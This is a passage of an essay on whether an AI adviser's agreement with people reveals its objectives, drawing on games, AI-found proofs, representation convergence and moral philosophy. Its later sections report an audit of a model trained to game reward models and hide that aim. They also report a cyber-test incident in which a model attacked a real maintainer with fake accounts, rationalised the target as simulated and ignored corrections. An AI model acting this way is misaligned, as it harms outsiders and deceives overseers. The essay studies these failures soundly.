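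The analogy also assumes that the adviser has a single objective. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that language models learn from texts expressing many different goals and values, and that their answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent values. AlphaZero plays to win in every position, but an adviser that seems to put a patient's good days first in one conversation might weigh them differently when a hospital manager asks about costs.

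A chess program and its opponent also know which moves are legal, but when a mayor asks an adviser how to reduce traffic deaths, the adviser decides which options to mention. Suppose a lower speed limit would serve the mayor's aims best, but the adviser offers only cameras, new crossings and a publicity campaign. The mayor may well agree with the adviser that cameras are the best of the three. An observer who compared their rankings would find perfect agreement, although the adviser's aims might have shaped the list.

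When AlphaZero's network overrated a kind of position, the program lost games from it, and training corrected the estimate. Policy decisions get much weaker feedback. If the mayor lowers the speed limit and deaths fall from 50 a year to 40, she still doesn't know how many people would have died without the change, and she can't tell from the figures whether any lives saved justified the slower journeys. An adviser with a slightly wrong aim, such as one that ignored deaths among cyclists, could advise her for years without any result revealing the error. CoinRun showed that even an accurate score doesn't guarantee the right aim, but the score did let the researchers see that something had gone wrong once they moved the coin.

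Practice brings players closer to the best play, and players with the same goal tend to converge as they approach it. AlphaZero could play as many games as its makers could pay for, whereas someone who forecasts US presidential elections gets only one to practice on every four years. Competent people with the same aim often disagree on hard policy questions, so such disagreement is weak evidence that their aims differ.

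Close agreement on hard questions can be suspicious. Suppose an adviser that shared the mayor's aim but reasoned independently would agree with her on 60% of them. It would agree on ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. If her adviser agrees with her on all ten, a likelier explanation is that it learned from the same sources or worked out what she wanted to hear.

Cases that reveal a system's objectives are easiest to arrange in programming and mathematics. For example, a researcher can give a system a programming task whose tests it could pass by cheating, and see whether it cheats. In policy and ethics, researchers can usually only describe a hypothetical case, and what a system recommends for an imaginary country may differ from what it would do with power over a real one.

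### Agreeing on every theorem

Mathematics comes closest to a game, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

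The Chinese news site IT之家 printed the communities' joint statement in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). The communities confirmed that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. They also relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had checked that Mathlib's version correctly expressed the hypothesis. Proof checkers can't check this, because they will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so even in mathematics people have to specify what they want proved.

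The checks settle whether the theorem is true as firmly as checkmate settles a game, but they don't show what the system that found the proof was trying to achieve. A competent system would accept a correct proof whatever its aim, so its agreement with the theorem has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two aims, as does its agreement that 17 × 24 is 408.

Mathematicians and AI companies can agree on which theorems are true and still disagree about what mathematics is for. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they regard solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding. They argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, and they worry about hurried announcements,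 missing credit to earlier work, and ideas that nobody takes the time to develop and teach.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* noted that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. Alpöge acknowledged a similar gap in the later Riemann proof and described releasing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

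A failed attempt at a proof can still produce understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls learning a lot from a failed attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two positive cubes is never itself a cube. Gowers wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, which for 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between *those* are always 6. Gowers noticed that for nth powers, repeating this process ends in a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n.

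An observer could tell the two aims apart only in a case where they conflict. Suppose a system has enough computing time either to settle ten open problems with proofs nobody can follow, or to settle one with a proof that a graduate student could learn from. A system that aimed to solve as many problems as possible would settle the ten, while a system that valued human understanding might choose the proof the student could learn from, even though both would accept all eleven proofs as valid.

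Some mathematicians think the declaration misses the point. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" because people can use a truth before they understand it. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan says there was never any reason to expect companies with commercial objectives to share mathematicians' purposes, and points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the economics of the field led people to mistake the residue of mathematical work for its product long before AI.

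This makes mathematicians' objective hard to infer from their record. Peter Scholze, another signatory, said in a Universiteit Leiden article (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. But someone who looked only at hiring and journal acceptances might conclude that mathematicians want to prove as many theorems as possible.

The dispute is about the goals of companies and mathematicians, which may differ from those of the AI systems. A company that wants headlines could still train a system that explains its proofs well. So even in mathematics, the field most like a game, neither the proofs nor the company's motives show what the system is pursuing.

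### Do strong learners represent the world alike?

The human concepts found in AlphaZero might reflect a pattern that extends beyond chess. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and treats inputs with similar lists as similar. The paper proposes that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with pictures and text as two kinds of shadow.

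The researchers compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, they would find the pictures that the vision model places nearest to it and the captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. If each model picks ten neighbours, and two of the captions belong to two of the pictures, the score for the lighthouse is 0.2. The score for the two models is the average over all the pictures.

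Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

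The match between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also acknowledge that specialised systems might not converge, and that researchers often try to make AI human-like, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that on some measures, networks that use longer lists of numbers look more alike even if they are unrelated. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be due to chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions,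 and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, convergence in overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items differed.

This local agreement is well above chance. By Gröger and colleagues' formula, if each item has ten neighbours among 1,001 items, two unrelated layers will share 1% of those neighbours on average. But the original theory predicts more than local agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues' idealized argument implies that the distances should match too.

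*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all the items using the set of links with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links, even after a correction for chance. The trend flattened as the researchers required the links to match more closely in length. Two medical models might therefore agree that a stroke is more like a migraine than like a broken leg, but disagree about how much more.

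Other results are less favourable. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives examples where, in much larger collections, a vision model and a language model each find a better match for an item but no longer choose the same one. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models are most alike in how they process their inputs, and more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. On one common measure, untrained models had a similarity of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. This suggests that much of the similarity came from the models' shared design, and that training made them less alike.

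Researchers also disagree about what the convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but denies that they are approaching a Platonic reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. The shuffling tests make it unlikely that all of the alignment is spurious.

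Even if Huh and colleagues are right, their hypothesis doesn't support inferring shared objectives, because it is explicitly about networks trained with different ones. If such networks all end up with the same representation, finding that representation in an adviser can't show which objective the adviser has. The two AIXI advisers in Cannell's exchange with dxu had identical, perfect world models and still made different plans.

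*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the view that a good representation captures the differences that matter for what a system is trying to do. On this view, representations would reveal more about goals, and bats and bees would represent the world alike to the extent that they face similar demands. If that is right, what a representation leaves out may be more informative than what it includes. If a doctor's adviser had no way to distinguish patients in pain from patients who were merely annoyed, the doctor would have good reason to doubt that it aimed to relieve pain. The ability to distinguish them would be weaker evidence of that aim, because a salesman would find the distinction useful too.

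### How different could an AI's aims be?

Quintin Pope makes a broader case for similarity in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared the space of possible minds to a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope finds this misleading because real things described by many numbers usually occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible combinations of those numbers. For example, almost no random arrangement of coloured dots looks like a photograph.

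Pope argues that the powerful minds people could build soon are also confined to a small region of the space of possible minds. Few learning methods work well, and evolution and AI researchers arrived at similar ones, which combine a model of the world that learns mostly by prediction with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Developers also have few sources of data, mostly human text, which makes AI systems even more human-like. As evidence that networks vary less than their size suggests, Pope cites researchers who joined parts of separately trained networks. In another experiment, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million.

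This is a good argument against treating an AI's aims as a random draw from everything conceivable, and it can reasonably raise the doctor's prior odds that her adviser shares some of her values. But a small region can still contain very different aims. Adjusting those 40 numbers turned a network that couldn't classify images into one that could, and a program that pursues a goal may differ from one that pursues the opposite by a single minus sign.

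People also have the aims that worry the doctor. They flatter each other, and they fill training courses to make money. So an adviser could be in the middle of Pope's region and still be trying to please her.

Pope adds that developers can most easily teach a model goals that many people pursue in its training data. But a model that learns from human text is also likely to imitate it. AlphaZero's resemblance to grandmasters was striking because it had never been trained on their games. A language model has probably been trained on many accounts of cases like its user's, so its agreement is much less surprising.

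The resemblance may also weaken as AI improves. Cheung, who co-wrote the paper on the Platonic hypothesis, argues in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026) that systems that surpass people may need representations unlike human ones. Cheung's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. A human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it, but it helped AlphaGo win. Both players' objective was to win, so the move was surprising because of AlphaGo's skill, not an unusual objective.

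An adviser much more skilled than its user should sometimes disagree with her, even if it shares her aim. If it never does, she has more reason to suspect that it is imitating or flattering her. Cheung recommends asking whether a system achieves the goals people care about instead of whether it thinks as they do. That works well for a Go game or a cure for a disease, where people can check the result. The mayor would find that question much harder to answer, because she may never learn what her other options would have achieved.

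### What people can learn from games

The evidence from games gives some reason to expect strong systems to agree on means. A strong chess program protects its queen, and strong systems in other fields will probably conclude that forecasters need accurate data and that patients need sleep. Such agreement can help a user judge whether advice is sound, but it is a poor guide to the adviser's objectives because systems with different objectives often favor the same means, a pattern called instrumental convergence.

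The need for cases that distinguish between objectives carries over more directly, especially when the agent responds to the person observing it. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider rangers who want to predict what poachers will do. Suppose the rangers patrol a forest half the time, at random. A trip there is worth 4 to one poacher if the rangers are absent and 0 if they are present. It is worth 2 to another poacher either way. Both expect 2 from going and 0 from staying home, so if their choices are as random as the mopping robot's, both go 88% of the time.

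The rangers could not learn which kind of poacher they face by watching alone. But if they patrolled every day for a while, the first poacher would expect a payoff of 0 and go half the time, while the second would still go 88% of the time. They would not know whether extra patrols were worth paying for until they had tried this.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in some games, no method based on observing a single fixed interaction can guarantee a good strategy, however many observations it uses. Their method varies the first player's behaviour to draw out informative responses. The gap between the resulting strategy and the best one shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions would roughly halve it.

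A doctor who always asks her adviser the same kind of question in the same way is in a position similar to the rangers'. She would learn more by varying what the adviser stands to gain, for instance by telling it that another doctor will make the decision.

She can't be as certain of her adviser's objective as she could be of an agent's objective in a game. She did not train the adviser, and she can't tell from one patient's good outcome whether the adviser was trying to help him, please her or fill the course.

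## Agreement with language models on moral questions

Suppose the doctor asks her adviser about right and wrong instead of about particular patients. Would it be wrong to enrol a man on a course that will do him no good, just to fill an empty place? The adviser says it would, because he would be giving up four months for someone else's benefit. Agreement here seems to reveal more about the adviser's objectives than agreement about a treatment, because the conclusion is itself about what is good.

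But an adviser that wanted to fill places could also condemn the practice, since doing so wouldn't hinder its aim and defending the practice would make the doctor suspicious. An adviser that wanted to please her, or that imitated people, would condemn it too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Predicting, judging and being moved

When a language model answers a moral question as a decent person would, it may be able to predict what people would judge, it may make the judgement itself, or the judgement may change how it acts.

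People can often predict moral judgements they don't share, and they don't always act on the ones they hold. An anthropologist can predict which marriages a village will condemn without thinking any of them wrong. A man who underpays his cleaner may sincerely think he is doing wrong and carry on. The doctor mostly needs to know whether her adviser acts on its moral judgements, and that takes different evidence from showing that it can predict people's judgements or that it holds its own.

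| Claim about the adviser | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It can predict moral judgements | It correctly says what most people would think, even about unfamiliar cases |
| It makes the judgement itself | It gives the same verdict when she rewords the question or argues against it |
| The judgement moves it | It gives up something it was pursuing when only the judgement stands in the way |

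A language model gets a lot of practice at predicting moral judgements, because human writing is full of praise and blame. It is harder to establish whether the model makes moral judgements of its own, since it can write equally well as a moral or an immoral character. If *The Persona Selection Model* is right, the judgements users see belong mostly to the Assistant, the character that developers reinforce after pre-training. Even if the Assistant's judgements are stable, they might have little influence on what the system does during a task.

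### Must a sincere moral judgement motivate?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can judge an act wrong and be completely unmoved. Internalists think this is impossible. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, states the strong version of their view, which is that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. Externalists think the motivation must come from something else, such as a separate desire to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% favoured externalism.

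Internalism has some appeal. If a dinner guest says that eating meat is wrong and then takes a second steak without reluctance, we start to doubt that he meant it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who fully understands morality but does not care about it. She might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Psychopaths may be real amoralists.

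Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they are making moral judgements. On one account, the professor uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. On another, she hasn't fully grasped the concept. Many internalists avoid the problem by claiming only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, say, or practically rational, and a language model might be neither.

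The dispute makes little difference to the doctor, because both sides would expect the same behaviour from her adviser. If it condemned filling places and then filled them without hesitation, an externalist would say that it had made the judgement and ignored it, while a strong internalist would say that it had never made the judgement. Internalism also doesn't let her infer the adviser's motives from its words. If a moral judgement has to motivate, she needs evidence of the adviser's motives before she can know that it has made one.

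### Would every good reasoner reach the same values?

Leventov's case for agreement on methods left open whether moral reasoning leads to the same values from any starting point. According to the convergence thesis, all minds would arrive at the same values given enough intelligence, information and time. If that is true and those values are good, a sufficiently intelligent adviser would have good values because of its intelligence.

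According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

One argument for moral convergence is that moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a being that reasons better than people should be able to ask this too, and it would presumably notice that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet. The philosopher Peter Railton adds that moral and general learning may depend on each other, citing evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, it may be hard to build a highly intelligent system that is insensitive to ethics.

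Dung replies that this confuses understanding with motivation. The paperclip maker could be the world's best moral philosopher. It would be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it came to care about people.

People sometimes change their final goals after reflection, which seems to count against this. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not entirely convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause, though they presumably still felt hungry. Dung also suggests that people and AI systems may differ, because training fixes many AI systems' goals through a process separate from their reasoning.

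Dung's reply works best for a system that already has a goal. Railton's point can also be read as a claim about learning, and a system that learned its goals and its understanding together might end up with decent goals by default. That would not make decent goals inevitable, and Railton does not say they are.

A second argument, from Olle Häggström, uses internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is motivated by it. If internalism is true and there are objective moral truths that can be known, a superintelligence would know them and be motivated to act on them. In the survey, 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths. If that view and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because believers in objective moral truth are more likely to be externalists.

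Strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. The argument treats it as a prediction about how intelligence affects motives, and the example of the amoralist professor shows why that is a mistake. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

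Dung also offers some evidence for orthogonality. Reinforcement learning can make a system good at maximising almost any reward function, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because that earned points. Dung infers that the reward function determines such a system's final goal, but the CoinRun agent that ignored its coin shows that this doesn't always follow. That agent is still some evidence for orthogonality, because it combined real skill with a goal nobody would have chosen for it. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems whatever its reward function.

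Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, question moral convergence among people as well as machines. They think much work on AI safety rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", that under ideal conditions rational agents who kept talking would end up with a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom that exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. Mathematicians later found that they could replace Euclid's axiom and still have a consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues suspect that AI safety could likewise do without convergence.

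The quilt in the paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than like seeing something true more clearly. On this view, cultures change partly by means other than rational argument, and lasting disagreement is normal. An AI would need to behave appropriately in each community instead of working out the one correct ethics and applying it everywhere.

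Critics objected that few alignment researchers believe in the axiom. Most think values can differ freely between equally rational agents, and worry about matching an AI's goals to people's goals rather than to an objective morality. The reply was that researchers may still rely on convergence without noticing, for instance when they propose that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. That proposal gives a clear answer only if people would then want roughly the same thing.

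The convergence thesis could be true even if AI safety does not need it. People still disagree about morality after thousands of years of discussion, but the thesis is about ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. It is therefore hard to test and a poor basis for trusting an adviser.

Evolution is another reason for doubt. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Sharon Street argues that natural selection did something similar to our values, because it shaped them heavily and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors have more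 children.

If Street is right, people may agree about morality because they share a history, and a mind with a different history need not agree. A language model shares some of that history because it learned from what people wrote. Its agreement with people is then not independent, just as an adviser's agreement with the doctor is not independent if the adviser learned from the doctor's own textbook.

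A defender of convergence can use the same kind of argument. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer claim that evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial benevolence. Good reasoners might therefore give up selfish values and converge on impartial benevolence. Dale and Saad call the standing of all such arguments extremely controversial. They also point out that such an argument could change an AI's values whether or not it is sound, so better reasoning might lead a model away from its original values.

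Even if reasoning does lead agents to converge on the right values, a model's agreement with people today is not very reassuring. A model trained only on texts from 1700 would probably have accepted slavery, as many people did then. If people still make moral mistakes, a system that had reasoned its way to the right values should disagree with them about something.

### Barnett's argument

Some older fears about AI concerned whether anyone could get human values into a machine at all. In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine gets her out by blowing up the building. He also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, and he didn't want anyone else to die in her place, but nobody could write down every condition of this kind.

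Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made the problem of specifying human values look much easier. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could read a description of a plan and identify what was wrong with it about as well as most people, although nobody had written out a list of everything people value. Developers could use the model's answers as a working measure of how good an outcome is. Barnett thought several prominent researchers had expected such a measure to be much harder to get.

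Barnett argued that people now had a usable description of human values that they could consult before building anything superintelligent. He did not claim that this solved alignment, since a system might still fail to pursue what the measure favoured. Nor was he arguing that those researchers had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

Defenders of the older view replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to know what people value, but had doubted that anyone could make it care. They argued that training corrects beliefs and preferences differently. An adviser with false beliefs about the heart will make wrong predictions about patients, and the flawed reasoning behind those beliefs will probably cause errors elsewhere. This gives a system that has learned half of medicine good reason to learn more. But an adviser that is indifferent to patients need not make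 any wrong predictions, so on this view a system that has acquired half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest.

Others answered that developers can create the pressure toward good conduct themselves. If half the training examples reward good conduct, a system is penalized for bad conduct just as it is for false predictions. Feedback can also become more precise as training continues. A model that has learned not to lie can then learn when a lie would be justified, much as a robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk.

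That is a fair reply for situations developers can check, but a different aim might show only in situations that never came up in training, as with the CoinRun agent. Barnett's argument is strongest as a claim about specifying values, and it weakens one reason for pessimism. The doctor learns much less from it about her adviser's motives, because an adviser with almost any aim could have the same understanding.

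A language model will make some mistakes when it judges moral questions, and a system trained to score well on its judgements may learn to exploit those mistakes.

### How closely models match people

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), a study by Dillion and another team, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher.

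A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's even when the two disagree about hard cases. Nearly everyone rates torturing a dog far below helping a neighbour move house. A model that got all such easy comparisons right would have a high correlation even if it misjudged most close calls. Similarly, doctors with very different thresholds agree about most X-rays.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models 22 moral dilemmas and compared the models' answers with those of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would have produced better results, the models were more inclined than the people to recommend doing nothing.

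A second study found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", unlike people, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A doctor who asked such a model "Should I tell the family?" and later "Should I keep this from the family?" might get "no" both times. The researchers traced these biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. An answer that depends on the wording is poor evidence that the model has made a judgement, let alone that it would act on one.

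Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra compared language models' stated values with their choices in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked models how much they agreed with particular values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values and actions that went against them. The test covered about 14,800 actions, 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The models' choices matched their stated values imperfectly, and the gap varied a lot between models and situations.

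The choices in that study were still answers to questions and had no consequences for the models. The models in all these studies are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may well match people more closely, but that would mainly be evidence of better prediction.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Researchers can give a model an objective and challenge others to find it, to test whether people can discover what a model is pursuing when its answers look ordinary. Samuel Marks and a large team did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

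The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models (the networks that score replies during training) rate highly, even when the rating is a mistake. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes, but held out a few. The model exploited the held-out mistakes too, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than only the specific behaviors it was trained on.

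Most of the model's replies looked like those of any helpful assistant. A user might have wondered about the chocolate in a savoury dish, but would have had no reason to connect it with an odd line in a poem. Asking the model about its motives didn't help much either, because the researchers had trained it not to reveal its objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a user would, did not find it.

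The successful teams searched the training data and found documents about the supposed mistakes. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, and found activity connected with reward models. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation could also reveal what the Assistant concealed, because the training against disclosure had mainly affected the Assistant.

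Most of this requires access that the doctor doesn't have, as does Obj-Disco, the method for recovering rewards. The audit was also easier than a real one in some respects, since the teams were investigating a model that someone had deliberately altered. Still, it shows that investigators can discover a system's objective even when its ordinary answers give little sign of it. This model's objective would have given it strong reason to answer moral questions in ways that reward models approve of.

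### When a model acts against its own verdict

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an unplanned chance to compare a model's moral answers with its conduct. It was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the company's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

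In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation.

If that was an honest mistake, telling the model the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the model submitted its code and edited its progress notes to add up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays the model then continued its task, and in others the researchers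 asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack. The model stopped in 22 of 25 replays and continued in the other three. It could therefore change course, and it apparently gave more weight to an instruction than to the information that a real person would suffer.

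There are two possible explanations for why Mythos 5's answers differed from its conduct. It may have known that it would harm someone and carried on, like the man who underpays his cleaner. Or it may have believed while working that the maintainer was simulated, and changed its mind only when someone asked. In that case, it might have cared about real people but been wrong about whether the maintainer was one.

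In some attacks, Mythos 5's reasoning described the target as simulated, but in many others it did not address real-world harm at all. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task. Less capable Anthropic models gave such reasons less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

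They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They describe their evidence about the cause as indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, Mythos 5 resembled the people who, as Tversky told Aumann, disregard information they find unpleasant. Its objective seems to have affected its credences, which let it act badly without openly rejecting the moral judgement it gave when asked.

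Timing also mattered. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own replays, a warning about harm to real people cut the share of runs in which the model began the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this "momentum", meaning that the model became convinced from its own progress notes that its approach was already sound. This may explain why AISI's clarifications, which came when the model was about to submit its code, had no effect. The same consideration could therefore influence Mythos 5 at the start of a plan but not halfway through.

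Other models showed the gap too. AISI compared seven models in these replays, and six often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

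AISI also tested eight models in 100 varied simulated scenarios. Each model had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
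| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved equally well by this measure, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it thought an attack would be difficult, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly flagged the results it was getting as fabricated.

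Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and the company may have made them care more about staying within limits. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better motives and how much from recognising the test, since a model that held back only because it thought someone was watching would also have scored 0%.
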